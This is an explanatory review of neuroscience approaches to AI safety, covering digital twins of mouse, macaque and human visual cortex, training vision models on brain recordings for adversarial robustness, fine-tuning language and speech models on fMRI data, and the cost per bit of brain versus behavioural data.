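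Edgar Walker, Andreas Tolias and colleagues introduced the method in mice in 2019. The images they designed with their twin activated V1 neurons more strongly than control images did, and many contained more complicated patterns than the striped patches that textbooks describe as ideal for V1. In the same year, Pouya Bashivan and colleagues used a network to design images for macaque V4, and some of these images made neurons fire at higher rates than natural images do.

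These experiments are the best evidence that twins capture something causal about vision, because a model that had only memorised the statistics of natural photographs would probably fail on images built to be extreme. Mineault and colleagues also think choosing stimuli this way could cut the recording time a twin needs, since a well-chosen image reveals more about a neuron than a random one.

### The Enigma Project

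The largest programme built around digital twins is the Enigma Project, a non-profit research organisation at Stanford that began in August 2024. Tolias, a co-founding director, told Stanford University (2025) that twins are appealing because a very accurate model lets researchers do many more experiments. The project aims to go well beyond vision. According to Stanford University's *The Enigma Project*, the goal is to train a single model on what an animal sees, how its neurons respond and what it does, using networks with about a billion adjustable weights.

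The biggest result so far with the project's support is *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, April 2026), a model trained on 323 recording sessions from 73 mice, with more than 2.3 million neurons in total. The network learned to fill in different hidden parts of the data, so it can predict neurons' activity from a film, from their own recent activity or from other neurons. It can also infer the mouse's running speed and gaze from neural activity. It beat specialised models on nearly every task.

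Willeke and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether brain models improve with scale as language models do. They trained networks with between 1 million and 300 million weights, and found that predictions of neural activity stopped improving much after 80 million. More data kept helping, but slowly. One of their smaller networks had to forecast the next second of activity from the previous second and the film. When the training set grew from 8 sessions to all 323, its correlation with individual recordings went from 0.25 to 0.32. (These figures look low partly because they include the noise that no model can predict.)

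That sort of gain from a forty-fold increase in sessions fits the shallow slope that Mineault and colleagues found for the core. It also suggests that the project's billion-weight networks won't help much until somebody records more varied data. Willeke and colleagues ask for richer tasks and stimuli as well as more neurons, which seems right, since their mice mostly watched films and pictures.

Tolias's laboratory also studies macaques, whose vision is much closer to human vision. Stanford University's *Open Postdoctoral position, faculty mentor Andreas Tolias* describes recordings with high-density probes in awake, behaving monkeys. A 2026 study from the group used digital twins of macaque V1 and V4.

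The project only briefly states its link to AI safety. In a Stanford University job notice, *Machine Learning Research Scientist (1 Year Fixed Term)*, the project describes its brain model as a "key resource for aligning artificial intelligence models with human-like neural representations". Aligning here means making a model's internal activity resemble the brain's. That may make the model's perception more robust, but it is different from getting an AI system to pursue what people want.

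The Simons Foundation's short profile *Andreas Tolias, Ph.D* gives his aim as AI that is "smarter, more efficient, and inherently interpretable". Only interpretability is a safety goal, and making AI smarter is the kind of capability gain that Tolias and his co-authors on the roadmap hoped to avoid. The project looks like a neuroscience programme with possible safety benefits, and is probably best judged as one.

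### Twins of the human brain

Digital twins of the human brain rely on scans, which need no surgery. In March 2026, Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) presented a model that predicts how the brain responds to almost any sight or sound, at 70 times the resolution of similar models. Meta calls it a digital twin of human neural activity and suggests that researchers could use it to test theories without human subjects. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes a separate project that is collecting new scans for a model of the whole human brain.

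*Noema* (Adeli, 2026) describes a model trained on high-resolution fMRI from people looking at pictures. The model can predict brain activity from an image, recover what the person saw from the activity, or use activity in some regions to fill in missing data from others. It can also simulate how changing the activity in one visual region would affect the others, an experiment that would be hard to run on a person. Adeli compared these simulations with how activity in real regions varies together when someone sees the same picture several times. The model matched the real pattern better than a simpler statistical model did. That is encouraging, but two regions can vary together because a third drives both, so confirming the simulated effects would require disturbing the region in a real brain.

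These models meet a looser standard than the mouse twins. Scans combine the signals of many neurons, and Mineault and colleagues warn that many models can explain such data equally well. They would prefer to train a twin on single neurons in macaques, then use human scans to adapt it to people. This seems sensible, though it depends on human and macaque vision being similar enough for the model's core to transfer.

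### Why predicting neurons is not yet understanding them

For AI safety, the purpose of a digital twin is to learn why animal vision is robust. Even a twin that predicted every neuron's response perfectly would still be a network with millions of weights, so a researcher who could not explain the cortex might not be able to explain the twin either.

Two twins can also predict neural activity equally well but work differently inside. Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, trained eight twins of mouse V1 on the same recordings from three mice running freely in an arena. The twins differed only in the kind of network that processed the images. Lima and colleagues then froze the twins and tested how well a simple classifier could identify which of eight angles a striped pattern had from each twin's internal activity. Two of the twins had almost identical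 prediction scores, with correlations of about 0.53, but the classifier was right 78% of the time with one and 61% with the other.

At most one of those two can match how the mouse's cortex represents angles, and the prediction score can't be used to tell which. The score is still of some use, since across all eight twins the better predictors also tended to do better on the angle test. But a safety researcher who found an interesting mechanism in one twin would want to see it in several others before believing it exists in the mouse.

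A Stanford group (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) tried to use twins to explain neurons automatically in *Letting the neural code speak*, starting from the position that "prediction does not yield interpretation". They worked with twins of 438 neurons in macaque V1 and 205 in V4. For each neuron, they ran 1.2 million images through the twin and selected the 15 predicted to excite the neuron most and the 15 predicted to excite it least. A language model used detailed captions of those images to write a short description of what seemed to excite the neuron, such as a certain combination of colour, shape and texture. An image generator then made new pictures from the description, and the twin predicted the neuron's response to them.

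The descriptions worked well by this test. The new pictures produced a predicted response above the 95th percentile for natural images in 96% of V4 neurons, compared with about 10% for random images. Pictures based on descriptions of what suppresses a neuron pushed the predicted response below the 5th percentile for almost 98% of V4 neurons but only 56% of V1 neurons, possibly because V1 neurons respond to details too fine to put into words.

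The method's weakness is that it uses the same twin to produce and test the descriptions. If the twin is wrong about how a neuron responds to an unusual texture, the language model's description will repeat the mistake and the test will not catch it. Showing the generated pictures to the monkeys, as in an inception loop, would reveal whether the descriptions are correct. Even a correct description covers only what a neuron responds to, not how the circuit computes that response, which an engineer would need to know to copy it.

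Smaller twins may be easier to explain. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* models V1 with twins that have only two layers of processing, which a person might be able to follow from start to finish. The Enigma Project instead builds very large models and then hires people to analyze how they work. Its job notice for that role, *Research Engineer*, covers automated tools for finding circuits inside its brain models. Willeke and colleagues concede that large networks of this type are hard to interpret, and that this limits what biologists can learn from them.

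The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reported in November that neuroscientists disagreed about whether models that predict brain responses will help the field understand how brains work.

### What a safety researcher could do with an accurate twin

The most direct use would be to look for images that fool the cortex. A researcher could take a photo of a dog, use the twin to find a faint pattern of noise that changes the predicted response of many neurons, and show the altered photo to the animal. If the real neurons' responses barely change, the weakness is in the twin. The researcher can add the new recordings to the training data and search again. After enough rounds, the twin should resist the attacks that the animal resists, and comparing it with the first version might show what changed.

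Mineault and colleagues recommend something similar, and they name the lack of recordings with adversarial images as a bottleneck. When they wrote their 2024 review, they knew of nobody who had trained a network purely to imitate neurons at scale and then tested whether it resisted attack. This is a serious gap in the argument. A twin is still an artificial neural network, and high accuracy on natural videos, or even on drifting stripes and flashing dots, doesn't show that it has the animal's robustness. Wang and colleagues didn't design any of their new stimuli to fool the model.

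Twins could also help train better AI models, because their predictions are free of the noise in raw recordings and are available for any image. An accurate human twin might let a machine estimate how a person perceives a scene. For instance, a delivery robot could check whether a pedestrian was likely to have noticed it in poor light. The same twin would presumably also help someone design images or sounds that manipulate people, since inception loops already produce pictures that activate neurons more strongly than natural images do.

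A further problem is that the best twins cover only V1 and the areas just after it, where neurons respond to edges, textures and simple shapes. A person who sees a chihuahua despite the added noise is also relying on later areas, and perhaps on memory and a second look. If the robustness comes from these, even a perfect twin of V1 would lack it. A twin of macaque V4 would come closer, but V4 needs the longest recordings of the three areas that Mineault and colleagues assessed, and they expect later areas to be harder still.

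A twin is also a snapshot of an adult brain, so it copies the result of evolution and the animal's experience but not the process that produced it. Engineers can't make a language model or a robot robust by adding a copy of mouse cortex to it. They would need a general principle or a training method. Mineault and colleagues accept that the direct path from neural data to robust AI is narrow, and put more hope in twins as a source of ideas for new algorithms. That hope is reasonable, but whether twins can lead to new algorithms is much harder to test than how well they predict neural activity, and so far none has.

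## Making vision models robust with brain recordings

Engineers might be able to use brain recordings to make a vision model more robust before anyone understands how the brain achieves robustness. Mineault and colleagues review attempts to do this with neural data augmentation, which adds recorded brain activity as a second target in the model's normal training. The result is a working image classifier, so researchers can attack it and measure how much the brain data helped.

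### Why brain data might help

A network can recognise a chihuahua from two kinds of feature. Robust features, such as the shape of the ears, still predict the label after a small change to the image. Non-robust features, such as a faint texture that is more common in photos of chihuahuas, predict it just as well on ordinary photos but fail once someone adds the right noise. Mineault and colleagues point out that possible non-robust features far outnumber robust ones. Ordinary training rewards accuracy on ordinary images, so networks tend to rely on both.

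A prior is whatever makes a learner favour some solutions over others before it has seen the data. Over a very long time, evolution selected priors that work in the real world, and the responses of visual neurons presumably reflect them. If two photos produce nearly the same activity in an animal's visual cortex, the differences between them probably don't matter much to the animal. A network that learned the same pattern of similarities might learn to ignore the same differences.

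Nearly all the recordings come from animals looking at unaltered images, which is the method's weak point, as it is for digital twins. Mineault and colleagues concede that nobody has a theory of why the method works.

### Adding the brain to the loss

Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, used calcium imaging to record about 8,000 neurons at a time in mouse V1. The mice saw 5,100 greyscale photos for half a second each. For each photo, the team listed the neurons' responses, gave more weight to the reliable neurons, subtracted the average response and scaled the list to a length of 1. They then calculated the similarity S of two photos by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding up the results. S is 1 if the photos produce the same pattern of activity and −1 if the patterns are opposite.

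Single responses were too noisy for this, so the team fitted a digital twin to the recordings and calculated the similarities from its predictions. They then trained an image classifier with the combined loss

L = L_task + α L_similarity

L_task is the usual penalty for wrong labels, and α sets how much the brain data count. For each pair of photos that the mice saw,

L_similarity = [arctanh(S_network) − arctanh(S_brain)]²

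where S_network is the similarity between the classifier's own internal responses to the two photos. The arctanh function stretches the scale near 1 and −1. As a result, the penalty for a similarity of 0.95 where the brain has 0.90 is about 50 times the penalty for 0.15 where the brain has 0.10.

The classifier learned to label greyscale versions of pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. The mice never saw these pictures. Each training step used one batch of labelled pictures and one batch of photo pairs from the mouse experiment. Adding the second batch roughly doubled the training time.

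The brain-trained classifier correctly labeled about 50% of test pictures with heavy random noise, while an ordinary one labeled about 20% correctly. Li and colleagues also searched for the smallest change that would make each classifier mislabel a picture. This was typically 0.0025 per pixel for the ordinary classifier and 0.0034 for the brain-trained one, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

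The controls make the second result less impressive. When the team shuffled the brain similarities so that they no longer matched the photos, the figure was still 0.0030, so more than half of the gain against attacks came from something other than what the mouse's brain had computed. The real data had a clearer advantage against random noise. Similarities taken straight from the recordings, without the twin, did not give the same boost.

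### Experiments with monkeys

Another option is to make the network predict the neurons directly. Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, trained one network both to label images and to predict responses in macaque V1, with the loss

L = L_task / σ₁² + L_neural / 2σ₂² + log σ₁ + log σ₂

L_neural is the average squared error of the predicted responses. Training adjusts σ₁ and σ₂ along with the network's weights, so nobody has to balance the two tasks by hand. A larger σ makes its task count for less, and the log terms keep both σs from growing until neither task counts.

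Safarani and colleagues tested common distortions such as blur, not adversarial attacks. Their network beat an ordinary one on 9 of 14 distortions. It did no better overall on simulated weather such as fog, which matters because self-driving cars are often given as a reason for this research. Shuffling the neural data removed the benefit completely, so the improvement here did depend on the monkeys' responses.

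In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) observed that networks with an internal layer resembling macaque V1 tended to resist adversarial attacks better. They therefore put a simulated V1 in front of ordinary image classifiers and called the result a VOneNet. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) extended the idea to the processing that happens before signals reach the cortex, and tested it on common image distortions.

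In a fourth experiment, researchers trained a network both to label images and to match the activity of neurons in the macaque inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects.

| Experiment | Recordings | Test | Gain over a similar network without brain data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | About 8,000 neurons, mouse V1 | Random noise | 13 to 23 points of accuracy |
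| Safarani and colleagues | 458 neurons, macaque V1 | 14 common distortions | About 9% |
| Dapello and colleagues | 102 neurons, macaque V1 | Strong adversarial attack | 18 to 37 points |
| IT matching | 188 neurons, macaque IT | Weak adversarial attacks | 10 to 21 points |

Mineault and colleagues list these gains in their review. The IT-trained network's 21-point gain is less impressive than it looks because the attack was extremely weak and could change each pixel by at most 0.001. Ordinary image files store 256 levels of brightness, so this is about a quarter of the smallest step such a file can store. The VOneNet result is the strongest of the four because the attack was serious and the images came from ImageNet, a large and varied set of photos. It also depends least on recordings, since the front end is a fixed design that engineers can copy without recording anything.

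### Adversarial training, the method to beat

All the gains in the table are over networks with no defence at all. Engineers already have a good defence in adversarial training, which looks for the weights w that minimise

average over images of max L(x + δ), with no pixel of δ larger than ε

At each step, the program searches for the small change δ to each image x that is worst for the current network, then trains the network to label the altered image correctly. Li and colleagues compared their classifier with a published network trained this way. A typical image had to be changed by 0.029 to fool that network, more than eight times the 0.0034 needed to fool theirs.

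Adversarial training, though, takes a lot of computation because it runs a new attack at every training step. It also protects best against the kind of attack used in training. A network trained to resist tiny changes to every pixel may do badly when an attacker changes a few pixels a lot. Li and colleagues found that brain data gave some improvement across several kinds of attack, which is a point in its favour.

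The computing power required is probably the best reason to keep looking for alternatives. According to Mineault and colleagues, the most robust networks on CIFAR-10 took about as much computing power to train as GPT-3.5, the language model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and were still less robust than people. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide. Human-level robustness on ImageNet is forecast to take several orders of magnitude more computing power than GPT-4 did.

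### The roadmap's own test

Mineault and colleagues ran simulations to test whether brain data could add anything to adversarial training. They replaced the brain with a "teacher", a small network already made robust by adversarial training. Unlike a brain, a teacher can supply any amount of data without noise.

They then trained "student" networks on unaltered examples from MNIST-1D, a computer-generated set of simple one-dimensional patterns that stand for the digits 0 to 9. Some students learned only the teacher's labels. Others also had to match the similarities between examples at each of the teacher's three internal layers, much as Li and colleagues matched those in the mouse brain.

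With the smallest training set, a student trained only on labels was right 45% of the time under attack. Matching the teacher's internal activity raised this to 62%, so robustness can pass from one network to another through clean examples alone. This matters for the whole approach because it answers the worry that recordings of ordinary images contain nothing useful about altered ones. But adversarial training without matching reached 68%, and combining the two methods added at most about 1 point.

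Mineault and colleagues estimate that achieving the one-point gain through adversarial training alone would take about twice the computing power. If the gain held for the largest robust networks, it could save a great deal of money. However, it comes from a tiny network and toy data, which is too little evidence to assume that it would hold.

The team repeated the test on CIFAR-10 and added noise to the teacher's activity to make it more like a real recording. Matching helped without noise, but the benefit shrank as the noise grew and eventually vanished. This result fits with the failure of the raw mouse recordings and is the best argument for building accurate digital twins first.

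Even the noisy simulations probably overstate what a brain recording of the same quality could do. The teacher had the same kind of layers as the student, did the same task, and was robust to exactly the kind of attack used in the test, none of which is true of a mouse's visual cortex.

### What a fair comparison requires

Mineault and colleagues criticise the field for comparing brain-trained networks with undefended ones, and recommend the benchmarks used to compare the best defences. Comparing with undefended networks made sense as a first step, when researchers wanted to know whether brain data had any effect. But a company worried about attacks would already be using adversarial training, so it needs to know what brain data add to that.

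A fair test of brain-data training against adversarial training would give both methods the same network, training images and computing budget. It would use several kinds of attack, including ones designed to break the brain-trained network, and report any loss of accuracy on ordinary images. The most useful comparison would probably be between adversarial training alone and adversarial training plus brain data, a combination Li and colleagues suggested in 2019.

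The test would also need a control that uses something easier to obtain than brain recordings. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) proposes one that replaces the mouse similarities in Li and colleagues' method with similarities between the photos' pixels, which requires no animals. The two measures are closely correlated (0.83). Much of what the network learned from the mouse may therefore have been rough similarities in brightness and layout that can be calculated from the photos alone. This isn't very surprising for an area as early as V1, and the objection may be weaker for IT, whose responses depend more on what an object is.

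### Whether robust networks are more like brains

If brains are robust because of how they represent images, networks that become robust by other means should also become more brain-like. Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed.

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from macaque V4 and IT. The networks were no more similar to the monkeys than ordinary networks were, even though adversarial training had made them much less similar to the ordinary networks.

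*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) is more encouraging. It used models that predict human fMRI responses in regions that prefer faces, bodies or scenes, and looked for changes to an image that would alter a region's predicted response but were too small for people to notice. These changes moved the predictions along directions that make sense for the brain region when the models were built on robust networks, but not when they were built on standard ones.

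These findings can both be true. Two networks can organise a large set of photos similarly overall but react very differently to a slight change in one photo, and adversarial attacks exploit such reactions. Similarity scores calculated from ordinary photos, which most neural data augmentation uses, may therefore be a poor guide to robustness.

Other work also suggests that "brain-like" is too broad a category. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that particular kinds of similarity to humans are closely associated with robustness, which would help researchers choose what to copy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) argued, conversely, that a network can resist attacks without categorizing objects as people do. Both properties matter for safety, because a robot that resists attacks is still unsafe if it consistently misclassifies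 children.

### Recording the response to adversarial images

If neurons ignore adversarial noise, researchers could train networks on neural responses to adversarial images instead of relying on robustness learned from responses to ordinary photos to extend to adversarial ones. The roadmap listed the lack of such recordings as a bottleneck in 2024, but one group had already made some.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, tested adversarial attacks directly on neurons in a macaque's inferior temporal (IT) cortex. They started with an adversarially trained network as a rough model of IT and used it to design a small change to each image that should alter the response at one recording site as much as possible. Each day for six days, they showed the monkey the original and altered images, then retrained the model on the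 real responses to design better attacks for the next day. Between the second day and the last, the effect of the smallest attacks grew 2.7-fold.

For each of 21 sites, they measured

sensitivity = average over images of max |r(x) − r(x + δ)| / σ

Here r is the site's response and σ is how much that response normally varies from one image to another. Dividing by σ makes it possible to compare a neuron's firing rate with the output of an artificial unit. The size of δ in this experiment is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so turning a single black pixel white gives a δ of size 1.73.

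The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in a standard network, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The gap with the adversarially trained networks may be larger than measured, because Guo and colleagues had complete access to the artificial networks but only an imperfect model of the monkey's neurons.

One site normally responded weakly to pictures of dogs, but a change of size 2.5 to a dog picture made it respond as strongly as it did to its favourite category. With changes of size 10, sites fired about 310 times a second on average, compared with 216 for their favourite categories, and the altered pictures usually didn't look like those categories. In a separate test, people could tell whether an image had a change of size 1 only 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

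This is a serious problem for the idea that copying visual neurons will produce robustness. If individual IT neurons are about as easy to disturb as the units of an adversarially trained network, a perfect copy might be no more robust than the networks engineers already have. The monkey may still have recognised the dog, because Guo and colleagues attacked one site at a time, and an animal presumably recognises a dog from the activity of many neurons. The researchers suggest that either primates are less robust than people assume, or the brain corrects such errors across the population of neurons or at a later stage.

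The second explanation seems more likely because faint noise rarely makes people misread a photo, but the experiment cannot show which explanation is right. It also used few sites and tested units one by one, whereas an attack on a classifier targets the final decision. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) went a step further by changing natural images to control the activity of a population of high-level neurons.

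The rest of the experiment proposed in the roadmap does not seem to have been done yet. Researchers would have to record neural responses to adversarial images at several stages of the visual system while the animal reports what it sees, train a classifier on those responses, and compare it with the best adversarially trained networks. If the images strongly disturb responses in V4 and IT but the animal still answers correctly, researchers would know to look for the correction at later stages of processing.

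### Vision in the newest models

The networks in these experiments are small by current standards. Frontier models, the most capable AI systems, now handle images as well as text, but vision is still one of their weaker areas. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in November on 544 questions that people find easy. In one question, the model is shown a group of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front that have no steam rising from them.

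The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then grouped the questions into families of four close variants and required a model to be right consistently across variants and repeated tries. On that measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving a model more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. The choice of questions may partly explain this pattern, since each family started from a question that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

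In the same month, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) found much lower scores in *HumanSightBench*. Three people independently answered each of its 2,876 questions correctly. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of them within three tries. No model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions. Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably, so these scores describe the remaining hard cases, not everyday use.

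When a model misreads an image, its later actions can also fail. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive spatial puzzles on a screen. Perception errors caused 57.1% of the failures, and the most common was misjudging depth. The models also misread the results of their own actions, which is a concern for any agent that needs to notice and correct its mistakes.

In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category of a spatial test that used real scenes, with the largest advantage in judging distance. People did better than the standard models on simulated scenes. These comparisons are only approximate because the people and the models answered different subsets of the questions.

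None of these four tests used adversarial images, so they don't measure how well the newest models would withstand a deliberate attack. They show that frontier models make visual mistakes even without an attacker. A similarity term from mouse V1 seems unlikely to help a model count mugs or judge depth. Brain data for that would have to come from later visual areas, in animals or people who are counting objects or judging distances. So far, the experiments on neural data augmentation have mostly used animals that only looked at one picture after another.

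## Fine-tuning AI models on human brain data

A model meant to learn about language or morals from brain data needs recordings from people. In Mineault and colleagues' version of this idea, which they call brain-informed process supervision, developers would fine-tune a working model (train it a little further) on people's decisions and on data about how they reach them.

Process supervision already exists in a simpler form, in which graders check each step of a model's solution to a maths problem. A grader who checked only the final answer would reward a solution in which two mistakes cancel out. Checking the steps has improved models' mathematical reasoning, but someone has to know what the correct steps are, and for many human decisions nobody can write them down.

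Suppose a driver brakes near a school because a ball has rolled into the road, and there is a speed camera on the same corner. A model trained only to copy the braking could learn to brake for cameras, and nobody would notice until a ball rolled into a street without a camera. A brain recording that showed what the driver was reacting to would rule out the camera explanation. Proponents hope brain data can do this for decisions that people make too quickly or intuitively to explain.

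Mineault and colleagues sketch three schemes:

- **Matching representations.** While a person listens to a podcast in a scanner, the model processes the same audio, and training pushes its internal activity to resemble or predict the person's brain activity. This is the language equivalent of the vision experiments on neural data augmentation.
- **Hidden brain tokens.** Reasoning models write out intermediate text before they answer. Here the model would first generate a prediction of the brain activity of someone working on the problem, then base its answer on that.
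- **Guiding search.** A program that plays Go explores a tree of possible moves. Training would make it visit each position about as often as a human player's neural activity suggests the player considered it.

The published experiments on language and speech use the first scheme, which is by far the easiest. The second needs recordings fast enough to follow a train of thought, but fMRI with one image every two seconds combines about five words of ordinary speech in each image. The third needs a way to tell from brain activity which move a player is considering.

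### The cheaper rival

Researchers can also learn something about how people think without recording their brains. Mineault and colleagues review several kinds of richer behavioural data that have already improved vision models.

In a similarity judgement, a person sees three pictures and picks the odd one out. Many such answers show which things people group together. One team trained a teacher model on these answers, used it to generate a far larger set of human-like judgements, and fine-tuned other vision models on that set. The fine-tuned models learned new categories from fewer examples and performed better on unfamiliar data.

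A soft label records people's uncertainty. If 70% of people call an object a mug and 30% call it a bowl, training can use

L = −(0.7 log p_mug + 0.3 log p_bowl)

where each p is the probability that the model gives to that label. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are also 0.7 and 0.3, so the model learns that the object is ambiguous. An ordinary label would push it towards certainty.

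Gaze and mouse clicks show which parts of an image people rely on. Models trained to attend to the parts people clicked depended less on fine, brittle detail and better resisted some adversarial attacks.

People can supply odd-one-out choices, soft labels or clicks through a web browser, so using a scanner to collect brain data is justified only if the data add something to these methods.

### Speech models tuned on story listeners

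Researchers have tuned language models on brain data since at least 2019, when *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models* used fMRI and MEG recordings from people reading a book chapter. Tuning improved the model's predictions of activity in language areas. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (Moussa, Klakow and Toneva, 2024) provided the first substantial evidence that such training also improves a model's capabilities.

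They used public fMRI recordings of eight people who each listened to 27 stories from a storytelling podcast, 6.4 hours in all. They started with three speech models of about 90 million weights each: Wav2vec2.0, HuBERT and part of Whisper. To each they added a layer that turns the model's internal activity into a predicted brain image, and they trained the model to minimise the squared error

L = ‖ŷ − y‖²

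where y is the recorded activity across 30,000 to 50,000 small cubes of brain and ŷ is the prediction. They tuned a separate copy of each model for each listener, and kept one story aside for testing.

Predictions of activity in the brain's higher language areas improved by about 30% for Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT, but not significantly for Whisper. All three models improved at recognising speech, identifying words and several other language tasks, even though the brain recordings covered less than 0.7% as much audio as Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT had originally trained on.

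Moussa and colleagues ran good controls. The benefit disappeared when they shuffled blocks of the brain data so that it no longer matched the audio. More training on the stories without brain data didn't help much, and tuning on the internal activity of a larger speech model generally helped less than tuning on brain data. The brain data evidently contained useful information about the meaning of speech.

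However, tuning the speech models on the internal activity of text models such as GPT-2 also improved performance on the two tasks where brain-tuning gave its largest gains. Some of the benefit of the brain data was therefore available from an ordinary language model. Performance on recognising emotion in a voice, the only task that concerned people's states of mind, improved slightly in one model and declined slightly in the other two.

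### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

Moussa and Toneva (2025) later made the method more efficient in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*. They trained one model on combined brain data from three listeners, with about 16 hours of audio for each. The tuned model needed only a fifth as much fMRI data from a new person to predict that person's brain activity as well as the original model did. It also did better on tasks involving meaning. Tuning took about six hours on two graphics processors, so scanning is the main expense.

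*Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) tested whether tuned models learn about the brain or only about scanners. ECoG records voltage from electrodes on the brain's surface and is much faster than fMRI. Tuning on fMRI also improved the models' predictions of ECoG, and more fMRI data kept improving them. Because the two methods have very different kinds of noise, this suggests the models learned more than the quirks of the scanner.

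Merlin and Toneva (2026) ran the reverse experiment in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*. They trained versions of BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama model to be bad at predicting the brain activity of people reading stories, while keeping them equally good at predicting text. Control models went through the same procedure with shuffled brain images. Across more than 200 language datasets, the "misaligned" models did worse overall than the controls, although the effect was unclear for GPT-2.

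Merlin and Toneva conclude that alignment with the brain is important for linguistic competence. A more modest explanation is that activity in language areas depends on grammar and meaning, so removing everything from a model that helps predict this activity will probably remove some grammar and meaning too. Merlin and Toneva also tuned models to align more closely with the brain, and these outperformed the controls in every setting. Compared with the original models, which is the comparison a developer would care about, the brain-tuned models did better in most settings but worse in some.

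None of this work measures safety. *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition* (Policzer, Braunstein and Toneva, 2025) comes closest. It tuned a model that processes video and sound on fMRI data from six people watching three seasons of the sitcom *Friends*. It used only data from the superior temporal sulcus, a region that helps people work out what others intend and feel.

The tuned models got better at detecting sarcasm in sitcom clips, including clips from other shows, but not at identifying emotion or sentiment in videos of people talking to a camera. Policzer and colleagues take this to mean that the benefit doesn't extend to situations unlike the training data. This is a particular problem for the safety case, because the main hope was that models that learned people's underlying process would still work in unfamiliar situations.

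### The null result on moral judgement

In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) directly studied moral judgement, a topic that matters to alignment. They used fMRI recordings from an earlier study in which people read short scenarios and rated how moral or immoral each action was. In 450 training runs, they fine-tuned four language models with between 108 million and 864 million parameters on these recordings, on the commonsense part of a moral judgement test called ETHICS, or on both.

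| Model | Average accuracy, ETHICS only | Average accuracy, ETHICS and fMRI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| BERT-large | 59.2% | 62.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.0% | 80.6% |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 64.1% | 52.9% |

The differences go in both directions and are small compared with the variation between runs. DeBERTa's large drop, for instance, comes from comparing nine runs with three, and individual runs ranged from about 50% to over 90%. Karpov and colleagues conclude that the brain data did not help.

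The tuning also failed at the earlier step of making the models more brain-like. The correlation between predicted and actual brain activity was 0.217 for BERT-large before tuning and 0.213 after, and the other models didn't improve significantly either. The experiment therefore can't show whether a more brain-like model would judge better. Mineault and colleagues suggest that there was too little data, which is plausible given that the speech experiments had hours of recordings from each person.

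Even a positive result would have had limited value for safety, because ETHICS tests whether a model can identify what people consider wrong. A model can do this accurately and still act wrongly when its training rewards doing so.

### What a bit of brain data costs

Mineault and colleagues propose that brain data could be worth collecting if they provide more information per dollar than behavioural data. They measure information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers.

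*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) takes its main benchmark from a survey by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, who estimated that people produce about 10 bits a second in a wide range of activities. The 2026 paper uses typing to explain the measure. The choice of key counts as information, but how hard the typist presses it doesn't, because that doesn't change the text. A very fast typist might produce ten characters a second, and English is predictable enough that each carries about one bit, which gives a total of about 10 bits a second.

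| Source of data | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Speech | 39 |
| Other overt behaviour | About 10 |
| Electrodes in the brain, decoding speech | 13.3 |
| fMRI, decoding text | 7.0 |
| EEG (electrodes on the scalp), spelling | 1.3 |
| fNIRS (infrared light through the scalp), telling three mental states apart | 0.08 |

These are the best reported rates in the roadmap's 2024 survey for the tasks listed. The fMRI figure comes from *How Many Bytes Can You Take Out Of Brain-To-Text Decoding?* (Antonello, Tang and colleagues, 2024). EEG can reach almost 17 bits a second when a person chooses between flickering symbols on a screen, but the flicker produces that signal, so it reveals little about thought.

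Implanted electrodes exceed the benchmark of 10 bits a second and fMRI comes close, but both provide fewer bits a second than speech. If an hour of scanning costs $600 and an hour of an online worker's time costs $15, a worker producing 10 bits a second provides 36,000 bits an hour, or 2,400 per dollar. The scanner provides about 25,000 bits an hour, or 42 per dollar. At these prices, behaviour is nearly 60 times cheaper per bit than fMRI, and speech is more than 200 times cheaper. The ratio would change with other prices, but no realistic price for a scanner would close the gap.

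Mineault and colleagues accept that fMRI is too expensive to scale up and see it as a way to test the idea. For larger datasets they favour implanted electrodes, ECoG and functional ultrasound. The published rate for ultrasound is under 0.1 bits a second, but that was measured from a tiny volume of brain, and they expect a much higher rate with a wider field of view. A dense ECoG array has reached 45 bits a second in animals.

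The comparison is probably still too generous to brain data. A text decoder earns its 7 bits a second by recovering words, and a researcher who played someone a story already has the words. What matters for process supervision is how much the recording reveals about the person's thinking that their behaviour doesn't. Information theorists would write this as

I(process; brain | behaviour)

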